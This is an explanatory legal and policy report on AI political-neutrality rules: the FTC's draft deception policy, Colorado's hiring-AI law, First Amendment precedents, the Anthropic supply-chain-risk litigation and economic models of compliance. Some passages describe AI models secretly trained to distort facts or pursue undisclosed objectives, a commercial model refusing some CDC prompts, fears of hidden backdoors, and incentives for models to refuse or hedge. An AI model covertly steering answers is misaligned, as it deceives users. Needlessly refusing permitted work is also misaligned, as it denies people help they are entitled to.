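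The FTC would let a company avoid liability by telling consumers clearly that its model is designed to put other objectives ahead of those they requested or would expect. A sentence in the terms of service would not be enough, nor would a single notice that later marketing obscured. A developer could therefore sell an openly progressive or conservative chatbot, as long as it kept reminding users of its political leaning.

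Publishing a system prompt probably protects a federal supplier under Executive Order 14319, but it would be unlikely to satisfy the FTC, because few consumers would read it. Arnold & Porter also ask whether a company could simply state that its outputs are designed to comply with the law, including anti-discrimination law, a question the draft leaves open.

### One hiring tool, two governments

Colorado's original AI Act, passed in 2024, required companies that built or used high-risk AI systems to use reasonable care. The FTC objects that the law pushed developers to avoid outputs that might cause a disparate impact, which means a worse result for one group even if nobody intended it. But *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that Colorado had already repealed those rules when the FTC published its draft.

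The Colorado General Assembly's replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers technology that materially influences decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care and some other services. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the bill drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments but keeps disclosure and record-keeping duties. Only the state attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

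Developers can still be liable under Colorado's existing discrimination laws. Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision Making Technology* explains that a developer and its customer share liability according to fault, and that the developer is liable only if the customer used the tool in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed or contracted for. The FTC acknowledges that Colorado revised its law but argues that the new version raises similar concerns because a developer may still be held responsible for what its customers do.

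Suppose a developer markets a tool for scoring job applicants to employers as a way to find the best performers. The tool passes 50 of every 100 applicants under 40 but only 25 of every 100 older ones. The developer finds two causes of this gap. The tool gives weight to graduation year, which does not predict performance, and to experience with recent software, which predicts performance a little but is more common among younger applicants.

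Removing graduation year lets 40 of every 100 older applicants pass and makes the scores more accurate, so Colorado and the FTC should both accept this change. The attorneys general argue that correcting bias in this way improves a product, and the National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* also rejects the idea that addressing bias makes a system less accurate.

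To close the rest of the gap, the developer would have to give less weight to software experience, which would make the scores slightly worse at predicting performance. The two governments' policies conflict on this point.

| What the developer does | Risk under Colorado discrimination law | Risk under the FTC's draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaves the tool as it is | Highest, since a court may find the gap unlawful | Low, unless the developer advertises the tool as fair or lawful |
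| Removes graduation year and tells nobody | Lower | Low, because the scores become more accurate |
| Also gives software experience less weight and tells nobody | Lowest | High, because the employer asked for the best performers |
| Does the same and tells every employer prominently | Lowest | Low |

Leaving the tool alone also carries risk under federal law. The attorneys general note that iTutorGroup paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's claims that it used software to automatically reject older applicants. They add that selling such a tool as a lawful way to screen applicants could be deceptive. A developer could therefore face a deception claim whether it secretly alters the scores or leaves them alone.

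### Does federal law override Colorado's?

Federal law can displace a conflicting state law even if Congress did not expressly provide for it. This happens when nobody can obey both laws, or when the state law is an obstacle to Congress's goals. The FTC argues that Colorado's law is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts" with Section 5.

The hiring tool shows why the first kind of conflict is hard to find. A developer that adjusts its scores and prominently discloses the adjustment to employers has obeyed both governments. Sayyed argues more generally that a company deceives people only when what it tells them doesn't match what its product does, so accurate disclosure removes the deception, whatever the state requires of the product.

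The FTC would do better to argue that Colorado's law is an obstacle. It could say, as Arnold & Porter suggest, that the state presses developers into changes that are difficult to disclose fully. A developer can easily explain one adjustment to an employer who buys a scoring tool, but it is harder to explain every such adjustment in a general chatbot that thousands of employers use for many purposes. The draft also extends to the expectations of people on whom a customer uses the system, such as employees, so the developer may have to consider people it never deals with. Sayyed answers that a burdensome disclosure is still possible, and that this kind of obstacle is not enough.

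Both Sayyed and the attorneys general say the FTC cannot settle whether federal law displaces state law by issuing a policy. Courts decide that, and Sayyed notes that they give limited weight to an agency's opinion when the agency has not gone through formal rulemaking. A developer that ignored Colorado's law because of the FTC's draft would be taking a considerable risk. The draft is more immediately useful to a company that Colorado has already sued, which could cite it in its defense.

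### Objections to the factual premises

Fentonmiller (2026), writing for the technology site Techdirt, calls the draft a proposal in search of a problem because it does not identify a single false advertisement or deceived consumer. The lack of examples would not defeat a future case, since the FTC needs to show only that consumers were likely to be misled, but it does weaken a claim about what an entire industry has promised and may be doing. Sayyed found that the main factual support for the idea that companies secretly train models to distort facts was one news story about remarks by an Anthropic employee, which is weaker evidence than the FTC expects advertisers to have for their own claims.

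Other critics dispute the idea that a model's outputs are truthful until someone interferes with it. The attorneys general, like Public Knowledge and its co-signers, object that no unaltered model exists. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) describes the draft as resting on a fundamental misunderstanding of how companies build AI systems and of what "accurate" means.

This objection is weaker for simple questions of fact. If the best studies find that a policy eliminated 10,000 jobs, and a developer trains its model to answer 1,000, the FTC can check the answer against the studies without comparing it to an unaltered model's. The objection is much stronger for requests with no single correct answer. Sayyed's examples include advice about a marriage, a persuasive essay and a judgment on a disputed historical question. When there are many good answers, the FTC cannot measure how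 far a model's answer departs from the best one.

The draft also does not list the objectives that developers must disclose. Its examples are "equity", the correction of historical injustices, the avoidance of disparate impact and "left-wing ideology". A footnote exempts cybersecurity limits and refusals to produce content that the Constitution does not protect. Sayyed accepts that these exemptions may be sensible but says they do not follow from the deception test, since an undisclosed safety refusal also steers users away from what they asked for. He would treat every hidden objective the same way, as actionable only if evidence shows that consumers expected something else and that the difference mattered to them. Without such a rule, a cautious developer is likely to conclude that diversity goals are risky and that conservative ones are less so, much as a supplier would after reading Executive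 Order 14319.

The FTC has declined to judge political balance before. Szóka and colleagues recall a 2004 petition asking the agency to investigate whether Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" was deceptive. Timothy Muris, then the FTC's Republican chairman, refused because the agency could not have assessed the petition without judging the news coverage. In 1967, by contrast, the FTC had ruled against Rodale Press for advertising that readers of its health encyclopedia could prevent most diseases. Medical evidence could disprove that claim about what the book would do for its buyer. Thedescription "Truth-seeking AI companion" is much closer to the Fox slogan than to Rodale's claim.

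Opposition to the draft crosses party lines. The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-enterprise group, objects mainly on First Amendment grounds in *WLF Urges FTC to Withdraw Unconstitutional “Ideological Bias” Proposal* (2026). Jindia, Benavidez and Wood (2026), writing for a media-reform group, argue in *Comments of Free Press* that the FTC has no authority to dictate what AI systems produce. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, agrees with the FTC that state AI laws raise free-speech problems but wants the agency to show restraint in using its own powers too.

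### The case for the statement

The statement would require a company to be open about what it built, as the law already expects of companies that sell food or financial advice, but it would not require any model to be neutral. People can tell when a chatbot is slow or rude, but usually not when it has left out an inconvenient study, particularly if they asked because they knew little about the subject. Someone who pays for an assistant advertised as truth-seeking has a fair complaint if its developer secretly trained it to mislead them.

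Such concealment matters more when people rely on AI. *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) is a supportive comment from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national-security think tank. It cites Pew Research Center surveys showing that about half of American adults use chatbots, up from a third in 2024. Pew also found that people who see an AI summary in search results click on a source cited in it only 1% of the time.

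FDD wants the FTC to extend its policy by treating the undisclosed influence of hostile foreign governments as a possible material omission. Its comment describes "model grooming", in which states flood the web with material that developers collect for training or that chatbots retrieve while answering. This change would make the policy less partisan, since hardly anyone in American politics defends Russian propaganda. But it would remove much of the protection for honest mistakes, because a developer could be liable for bias it had neither planned nor noticed.

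Sayyed, despite his criticisms, endorses the draft's basic legal points. AI companies have no exemption from Section 5, a good motive does not excuse deception, and fine print does not cure a misleading advertisement. He also thinks the existing policies on deception and unfairness are flexible enough to handle any real problem. If he is right, the FTC can already act against a developer that makes a specific claim of accuracy and secretly trains its model to violate that claim. The draft adds a presumption that the whole industry has promised accuracy, which is the part of the draft with the least evidence behind it.

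### State attorneys general and legislatures

In July 2025, Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about how chatbots had answered a request to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. Several had ranked Donald Trump last. Bailey suggested that these answers might violate Missouri's consumer-protection law and demanded internal records on how the companies shaped their models' answers. Microsoft received a letter even though its chatbot had reportedly declined to give a ranking. The outcome of the inquiry is unclear.

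Bailey's theory resembled the one the FTC adopted a year later, but he applied it to a more doubtful case. A ranking of presidents is an opinion, and the user had asked for it. To show deception, Missouri would need to identify a promise the companies had made about such opinions and show that the ranking broke it. But a company that receives a demand for documents has to pay lawyers long before any court considers whether the theory is sound.

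States enforce their own deception laws, so developers will still face the risk of state action whatever the FTC decides about its draft. Another attorney general could send letters like Bailey's even if the FTC withdrew the draft. If the FTC adopted it, the 21 attorneys general who opposed it could keep suing over discriminatory tools, at least until a court found their laws preempted. The same model might draw a complaint from Missouri for its answers about Trump and from Massachusetts for its treatment of older job applicants.

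Legislatures have written less about political viewpoint than these disputes might suggest. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developing or deploying an AI system with the "sole intent" of impairing a person's constitutional rights. Only the state attorney general can enforce it. The Act probably does not cover a chatbot that favours one party, because the First Amendment restrains governments, not private companies, and a developer nearly always has some other purpose as well. Senator Marsha Blackburn's proposal for a national AI law would go further by requiring audits of high-risk systems for discrimination based on political affiliation.

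## Court decisions on neutrality demands and vague speech rules

No published court decision appears to have ruled on the Unbiased AI Principles or the FTC's draft, so anyone assessing whether they are constitutional has to rely on older cases about social networks, broadcasters, artists and charities. The outcomes of those cases depend heavily on the government's role. The First Amendment almost always forbids the government to favour a viewpoint when it regulates what private parties tell each other, but the government can largely choose what to pay for when it spends its own money.

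### Regulating private speech

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered a Texas law that barred large social media platforms from removing posts because of their viewpoint, and a Florida law that limited how they could treat posts by candidates and news organisations. Texas wanted to correct what it saw as a bias against conservatives. Justice Kagan wrote for the majority that selecting and arranging other people's posts is itself expression, and that it is not the government's job to "'un-bias' what it thinks biased". On that reasoning, Congress could not simply order every chatbot sold in America to be politically neutral, if a chatbot's answers count as speech.

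*Moody* does not settle whether a chatbot's answers count as its developer's protected expression. The justices sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the two laws covered, and Justice Alito called the majority's discussion of moderation nonbinding. The majority also did not address feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. Justice Barrett asked whether a company still makes an expressive choice if it lets a language model decide which posts are hateful. A chatbot's answer about the minimum wage raises a similar doubt, since the developer chose the training goals but nobody chose the sentences.

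The ACLU (2026), a civil-liberties group, told the FTC that developers do make such choices. It compares OpenAI's published instructions for ChatGPT, which cover matters such as gore and the use of reliable sources, to a platform's moderation rules. In their *Comments* (2026), Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF add that users have their own right to receive information, whoever or whatever produces it. The ACLU treats some of what a model does, such as scoring job applicants or steering a car, as conduct rather than protected speech, so a developer could not use *Moody* to escape Colorado's discrimination law.

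Trial courts have decided parts of this question. The ACLU cites *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025) and *Babylon Bee v. Lopez* (2026) as holding that the First Amendment protects AI-generated political speech, but those cases involved people who had used AI to make their own political content. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a suit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida said she was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. No appeals court appears to have resolved the question. A satirist who makes a video with AI therefore has a much safer claim than a developer defending how its model words an answer.

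The FTC would argue that *Moody* does not apply because the agency is policing deception, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. That argument is stronger for a specific false claim than for an implied, industry-wide promise of accuracy. Public Knowledge and its co-signers ask what would happen if an agency announced that newspapers implicitly promise the truth, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideology must change its editing or carry a prominent disclaimer. A court seems very unlikely to allow that. A disclosure requirement may also fail in court, since the ACLU cites several rulings against laws that made platforms state their views on disputed topics.

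### Vagueness

The void-for-vagueness doctrine comes from the constitutional guarantee of due process. Courts strike down a law if ordinary people have to guess what it forbids, or if it gives officials so little guidance that they can enforce it as they please. In *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), the Supreme Court added that a vague law can also have a chilling effect on speech. Courts therefore demand more precision from a law that affects speech than from an ordinary business regulation. They also demand more precision when the penalty is criminal.

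Two Supreme Court decisions show how courts could treat words like "ideological". In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Court threw out indecency findings against broadcasters because the agency had tightened its policy only after the programmes aired. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), it struck down a ban on "political" clothing at polling places. The state's lawyer had told the justices that a shirt printed with the Second Amendment might be banned, but one with the First Amendment would be allowed. The formal question in *Mansky* was whether the ban was reasonable, not whether it was vague, but an official who had to sort chatbot answers into ideological and neutral would have the same trouble drawing a consistent line.

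A developer would still struggle to have the FTC Act itself declared void, because courts have spent decades working out what "deceptive" means. It would have a better chance arguing, as the broadcasters did, that it had no fair notice of how the FTC would apply the word to a particular training choice.

### Informal pressure

Officials can also pressure a private company informally, without a rule, to change what it says or carries. This is usually called jawboning. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that New York's insurance regulator, Maria Vullo, had offered to be lenient about unrelated violations by the insurer Lloyd's if it stopped doing business with gun groups. All nine justices agreed that this, if true, was unconstitutional coercion. Officials may criticise and persuade but may not threaten. Courts distinguish persuasion from threats by considering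 the official's wording and tone, the official's power to punish, whether the recipient took the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

An FTC official would clearly be coercing a developer by saying that an unrelated investigation would go better if its chatbot were kinder to the president. Missouri Attorney General Andrew Bailey's 2025 letters about chatbots' rankings of Donald Trump are harder to classify. He had the power to sue and cited the law he might use, which suggests coercion, but he demanded records rather than a particular answer. A developer that wins on the First Amendment question may still get no damages. An appeals court held in 2025 that Vullo had qualified immunity, so the NRA could not collect damages from her.

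### Buying and funding speech

The government has much more freedom to set conditions on speech it pays for. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court let it fund family-planning clinics on condition that the funded programme did not counsel patients about abortion. Rozenshtein places Executive Order 14319 in the same category because it works as a specification for a product the government wants to use. Even Public Knowledge and its co-signers, who think the FTC's draft is unconstitutional, accept that the order "may well be permissible" for models the government buys.

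Vague wording is less of a problem when the government is funding speech. Congress had told the National Endowment for the Arts, which gives federal grants to artists, to take into account "general standards of decency" and respect for Americans' diverse beliefs. Four performance artists who had been refused grants sued, and in *NEA v. Finley* (1998) the Court upheld the provision by eight votes to one. Justice O'Connor admitted that the language was opaque and might well be too vague for a criminal law or a regulation. But she thought the consequences were less serious when the government acts as a patron, and she read the provision as asking only that officials consider decency. She also left open a later challenge if the agency ever used such subjective criteria to penalise disfavoured views.

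*Finley* makes it unlikely that a supplier could get "neutral, nonpartisan" struck from a contract for vagueness alone. The vagueness doctrine therefore helps developers least in federal purchasing, where most of the neutrality requirements are. But the comparison isn't exact, because an artist who lost out under the decency provision only went without a grant, while a contractor who signs the Energy Department's clause makes a binding promise and can lose payment, or perhaps face a fraud claim, for breaking it. A court could reasonably treat the clause as closer to regulation than to patronage, at least when the government seeks damages.

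Under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, the government may not use a benefit, such as funding, to control speech that it could not regulate directly. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court voted six to two to strike down a requirement that groups receiving federal money to fight HIV/AIDS adopt a policy opposing prostitution. Chief Justice Roberts distinguished conditions that define what a programme will pay for from conditions that use the money to regulate speech outside the programme. He placed the requirement in the second category because a group can't profess a belief when spending federal money and then disown it the rest of the time.

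A contractor's own opinions get separate protection. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a rubbish hauler said a Kansas county had ended his contract because he criticised its officials. The Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors against such retaliation. Courts weigh the contractor's interest in speaking against the government's interest in running its services, a test developed for public employees in *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968). An agency can therefore reject a model for lecturing users, but it can't cancel a contract simply because the developer's chief executive criticised the president in an interview.

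### One model for the government and everyone else

Suppose a developer sells a model to the Energy Department and offers the same model to the public. To satisfy the department's clause, the developer retrains the model so that, unless asked, it no longer suggests adding encouragement for under-represented applicants to job advertisements. Private employers who use the model to draft job advertisements then get different drafts too, although no law regulates what the model tells them.

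The developer could argue that the government has done through a contract what *Moody* forbids it to do by statute. Its best precedent may be *FCC v. League of Women Voters* (1984), in which the Court struck down a federal ban on editorials by public broadcasting stations that took federal grants. The law gave stations no way to keep their federally funded work separate, so a station that got only 1% of its income from the grants could not editorialise at all. A developer with one model would say that a customer providing a small share of its revenue is likewise deciding what all its users read. Rozenshtein notes that the claim could rest on the public's right to receive the model's answers, so it doesn't depend on treating them as the company's speech.

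The government would reply that the developer may build a separate version. The clinics in *Rust* could still discuss abortion in a programme with separate funding and premises, and the Energy clause covers only the system delivered to the department. If the public's model also changed, the government would attribute that to the developer's preference for maintaining one model. Rozenshtein thinks fine-tuning several versions of one base model is feasible, though not trivial. He also points to the order's focus on intention and its exemption for disclosure.

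The Pentagon has used separate "Claude Gov" models since March 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the Anthropic litigation described below. But agencies don't always buy a government version. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using Anthropic's ordinary commercial model, which refused some of the agency's prompts until the company and its partners fixed the problem.

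Rozenshtein wrote in August 2025, before any agency had published a clause, and the Energy Department's clause leaves out much of what reassured him. It can cover even an unintended political lean that a model learned in pre-training, which the developer may not be able to remove easily from one version, and disclosure is not a defence. The developer therefore has a stronger case against the clause than against the order.

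AI developers probably still have a weaker case than the broadcasters in *League of Women Voters*. The statute there ruled out separation, whereas the obstacle for developers is the cost of running two versions, and for some products a different system prompt might be enough. A small company that could show it had no practical way to run two versions would have a stronger case than OpenAI or Google. A developer's case would also be much stronger if an agency required its public model to comply or made the company declare its opposition to DEI. Either demand would closely resemble the pledge in *Alliance for Open Society*.

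### Why self-censorship is hard to litigate

A developer with a good constitutional argument still needs standing, the right to bring the case. It must show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. Fear usually isn't enough. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), people said that Army surveillance of political activity inhibited them, but they lost because they could show no specific harm or threat. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and journalists had spent money to avoid surveillance that they could not prove was likely, and the Court held that they could not manufacture standing by inflicting costs on themselves.

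Under *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), a plaintiff can sue before it is penalized if it intends to do something that the Constitution arguably protects and the law arguably forbids, and if it faces a credible threat of enforcement. A developer might meet this test if it had announced an openly progressive chatbot and then received a warning letter from the FTC. A developer that had quietly retrained its model after reading the FTC's draft probably would not, because the draft isn't binding and the FTC might never have acted.

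Users who suspect that a chatbot has grown blander under government pressure are in a worse position. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users claimed that federal officials had pushed platforms into removing posts. They lost on standing, largely because the platforms had been moderating similar content for their own reasons and the plaintiffs couldn't tie particular removals to particular officials. A chatbot user would have to show that a model changed because of the government rather than customers, advertisers or a routine update, and most of the evidence would be inside the company. Such changes are less likely to reach court when a developer adapts smoothly to what it thinks officials want.

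A company has an easier time in court once an official has singled it out. In *Media Matters v. Paxton* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld an injunction against the Texas attorney general's demand for a media watchdog's records. The court treated the retaliatory investigation as an injury in itself. Courts in retaliation cases ask whether the official's action would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking, so a plaintiff that kept speaking can still win.

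### The order to stop using Anthropic's models

Anthropic made a retaliation claim of this kind in 2026. The Pentagon had demanded the right to put Claude to "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and directed every federal agency to stop using its technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

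The official ground was that Anthropic posed a supply chain risk, which the law defines as a risk that an adversary might sabotage or subvert a national security system. In a four-page memorandum, the Pentagon warned that Claude was a black box that "could contain hidden biases or backdoors" and complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The Pentagon relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to bring its challenge in two courts.

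| | Federal district court, Northern California | D.C. Circuit (federal appeals court) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What Anthropic challenged | The president's order, Hegseth's ban and the designation under one procurement statute | The designation under a second statute, on supply chain security |
| Outcome | Anthropic won on most claims, 27 August 2026 | The Pentagon won 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
| Retaliation claim | Upheld | Rejected |
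| Latest known step | The judge approved a permanent injunction | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, 13 October 2026 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own AI vendor. But she declined to apply the lenient *Pickering* test because a permanent ban across the government, combined with a boycott by contractors, went far beyond that choice. She added that the government would have failed the test anyway. The evidence showed that Anthropic could not reach or alter a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The day after the designation, the official who had written the memorandum told Anthropic's chief executive by email that they were "very close" to a deal.

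The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, let the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's conclusion that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block tasks it considered authorised. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether the company fits the statute's definition of a supply chain risk. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

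In both cases, the parties disagreed over what the Pentagon could use Claude for, not over the politics of its answers. The president's use of the word "woke" mattered in the California case as evidence of his motive. Anthropic had also alleged viewpoint discrimination, the claim closest to a challenge to a neutrality standard, but Lin decided the case without ruling on it.

The rulings could still affect a later dispute about neutrality. Under Lin's reasoning, an agency that found a model biased could stop buying it, but officials could not use the finding as a pretext to punish the developer for its public criticism. Katsas's reasoning could help an official who distrusts a developer's politics, because the Pentagon won by showing that it reasonably feared what the company might build into a future model, and did not have to show that the company had sabotaged one. That reasoning would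 be hard to extend beyond national security, where judges defer to the executive far more than usual. CCIA, a technology trade association, nonetheless warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a risk.

Customers reacted long before either judgment. More than a hundred businesses told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The California court treated these reactions as evidence of the harm the measures threatened to cause. They show how quickly a developer can lose business after a public accusation, but they don't show that any developer changed its model's political answers in response.

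The D.C. Circuit's decision may not last. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case and notes that it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

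## Economic and legal theory: how firms respond to an uncertain standard

A developer that signs a neutrality clause has to decide how careful to be before any official has said how much care is enough. John Calfee and Richard Craswell built the standard economic model of this problem in *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* (1984). They set out the mathematics in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), a working paper from the FTC's Bureau of Economics, and in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986). One of their examples is a railway whose sparks set fire to neighbouring fields, but the model applies to any firm that has to guess what the law requires.

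### Guessing the threshold

In a simple version with a fixed penalty, a firm chooses an amount of caution, $x$, which costs 1 per unit. For an AI developer, caution might mean more testing, more legal review or training the model to answer more guardedly. The enforcer will accept any amount at or above a threshold, $T$, but the firm learns $T$ only after it has chosen. If $x$ is below $T$, the firm is in breach and pays a penalty, $K$. Let $F(x)$ be the probability that $T$ is no higher than $x$, so that $1 - F(x)$ is the chance of a breach. The firm picks the $x$ that minimises its expected total cost, $C(x)$:

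$$C(x) = x + K\,[1 - F(x)]$$

Suppose the penalty is 10 and the firm believes that the threshold follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on 5. The standard deviation, $\sigma$, measures how unsure the firm is of the threshold.

| Standard deviation | Caution the firm chooses | Chance of a breach | Expected total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (threshold certain) | 5 | 0% | 5.0 |
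| 1 | about 6.7 | 5% | 7.1 |
| 2 | about 7.35 | 12% | 8.6 |
| 4 | 0 | 89% | 8.9 |

With a standard deviation of 1, a firm that chose 5 would have an even chance of paying the penalty. Moving from 5 to 6 costs 1 but cuts that chance to 16%, which saves 3.4 on average. The firm adds caution until any more would cost more than it saves, at about 6.7. It goes above 5 even though the enforcer is as likely to be lenient as strict, because it loses 10 if it just misses the threshold and gains nothing extra by clearing it by a wide margin.

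A little more caution saves the firm $K f(x)$ per unit, where $f(x)$ is the height of the bell curve at $x$. As uncertainty grows, the curve gets wider and flatter. At a standard deviation of 4, a unit of caution never saves more than about 0.997 but costs 1, so the firm does best to spend nothing and accept a probable penalty. The firm's choice changes abruptly, from about 7.3 at a standard deviation of 3 to 0 at only slightly above 3.

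Calfee and Craswell attribute the general result to two opposing incentives. Uncertainty weakens the incentive to take care because some careless firms escape liability, but it also strengthens that incentive because extra care raises a firm's chance of escaping. Firms that dislike risk tend more towards over-compliance.

The size of the penalty matters as much as the vagueness. If the penalty were 100 instead of 10, the firm facing a standard deviation of 4 would choose a caution level of about 13.6, far more than anyone is likely to require. *The Patterns of Digital Deception* (2024) cites the 1986 article for the point that uncertainty encourages over-compliance, especially when penalties are large. A very vague clause with a small penalty may therefore have no effect on a developer's behavior, while the same wording backed by a fraud claim could make the developer extremely cautious.

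### When an answer can fail on either side

Calfee and Craswell measure conduct on a single scale with one forbidden end, whereas a developer can violate political neutrality in either direction. Training a model away from left-leaning answers raises the developer's risk of being accused of right-leaning ones, so it can't protect itself just by going further in one direction.

Suppose the enforcer penalises any answer more than a certain distance from what it considers the political centre, and the developer is unsure where that centre is. If the permitted distance equals one standard deviation of the developer's uncertainty, an answer at the developer's best guess has a 16% chance of being judged too far left and the same chance of being judged too far right. An answer one standard deviation to the right of that guess has a 2% chance of being judged too far left and a 50% chance of being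 judged too far right.

The developer could also hedge, which leaves a 5% risk on each side, or refuse, which leaves no political content to judge. These choices also reduce accuracy or annoy users. The table gives the developer's expected total cost, using a penalty of 10 and invented figures for these other effects. If the enforcer also treats refusal as a breach, refusing carries a 20% chance of a penalty. If it treats hedging as a breach, hedging carries an extra 15% risk.

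| What the developer does | Cost before penalties | Either slant is a breach | Refusal is also a breach | Refusal and hedging are also breaches | Only a left slant is a breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers fully, aiming for the centre | 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 | **3.2** | 1.6 |
| Answers fully, leaning right | 0.5 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.7 | **0.7** |
| Hedges | 1.5 | 2.5 | **2.5** | 4.0 | 2.0 |
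| Refuses | 2.0 | **2.0** | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

When refusal doesn't count as a breach, it is the developer's safest option because it removes both political risks. When refusal does count as a breach, as it might have under the ban on "discretionary policies" in GSA's March draft, the developer hedges instead. An official who wants full answers therefore has to penalise hedging too, which is harder to define than refusal because some questions deserve a heavily qualified answer.

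The last column shows what happens if the developer expects the enforcer to punish only answers that lean one way. The developer no longer needs to refuse or hedge, because it can lean the other way. This can happen even if the law is neutral on its face, as long as the developer believes officials will act on complaints about progressive answers and ignore complaints about conservative ones. The order would encourage that belief, because its only example is DEI.

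If the developer thought the administration after the next election was equally likely to punish left-leaning or right-leaning answers, and had to choose one model for both cases, a full answer aimed at the centre would have the lowest expected cost, at 1.6. But developers update their models often, and one that can retrain cheaply after an election may do better by leaning towards whoever is in office.

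### Schauer on fear and legal error

The economic model treats wasted caution as a loss like any other. First Amendment lawyers care most about one kind of waste, the chilling effect on lawful speech. The leading account of it is still Schauer's *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (1978). All laws deter, and Schauer calls this effect benign when it
 prevents unlawful conduct and invidious when it reaches constitutionally protected activity.

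As Penney (2022) recounts in *Understanding Chilling Effects*, Schauer attributes chilling effects to a combination of legal error and fear. Even people who "know" that their speech is lawful must, if they are rational, allow for the chance that a court will decide otherwise. They also have to pay for their defense, even if they win. The punishments Schauer lists include fines, prison and "deprivation of governmental benefit", which could cover the loss of a federal contract.

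Vague wording makes errors more likely, but errors can also happen under clear wording. A developer might know exactly which test an agency will run on its model and still fear failing by bad luck, since any test samples only some of the model's answers.

Courts have sometimes responded by requiring proof of a guilty state of mind. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court worried that critics of officials would "steer far wider of the unlawful zone" if they had to prove every factual claim true. It therefore required officials suing for libel to show that the critic knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. The word "intentionally" in Executive Order 14319 could protect developers in a similar way. The Energy Department's clause mostly lacks that protection, so on Schauer's account it should chill more lawful output than the order does, even if officials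 apply both in good faith.

Penney considers this account too narrow and weakly supported by evidence. He argues that chilled people not only fall silent but also conform, because in uncertain situations they say what they think the social norm calls for. On that view, a worried developer might train its model to answer a question about affirmative action in whatever way now seems normal, perhaps by copying its competitors, instead of training it to refuse.

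Penney's theory is mainly about individuals, and companies with lawyers may behave more as Schauer expects. An encyclopedia entry, *Chilling Effect*, notes that a vague law can chill only speakers who know it is vague. Few people check the law before arguing in the street, but publishers, broadcasters and advertisers regularly take legal advice, as do large AI developers.

### Why a government might still prefer a standard

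The best theoretical defence of a broad neutrality standard comes from *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992). A rule usually costs more to write, because officials have to work out in advance what it should require. A standard costs less to write but more to use, because each firm has to interpret it before acting and someone has to apply it afterwards.

Suppose a detailed rule costs 100 to write and 1 each time someone applies it, while a standard costs 10 to write and 4 to apply. The standard is cheaper overall if it is applied fewer than 30 times, and the rule is cheaper after that. Standards therefore suit rare or varied conduct, because officials writing detailed rules for it would waste effort on cases that may never arise.

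Political neutrality in AI has some of these features. Few companies build leading models, and the models and the political disputes both change quickly. An official who wrote a detailed rule in 2025 about which topics count as contested would probably have had to rewrite it within a year.

But agencies apply the standard more often than the number of developers suggests, because each agency judges models for itself. Kaplow's defence also depends on someone eventually defining what the standard requires. If agencies settle disputes privately or choose another supplier, later developers learn nothing from those decisions and have to pay lawyers to guess again at what the standard means. He also notes that firms are more likely to comply if they can cheaply find out what the law requires.

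Later economists found other advantages to uncertain standards. *Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty* (Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci, 2026) considers firms that differ in how much caution costs them. When the legal threshold is known, many firms take exactly the care it requires. When it is uncertain, firms with low costs take more care and firms with high costs take less. This improves incentives for firms with unusually high or low costs but worsens them for those in the middle. A large developer and a small integrator might therefore sensibly make different efforts under the same vague clause.

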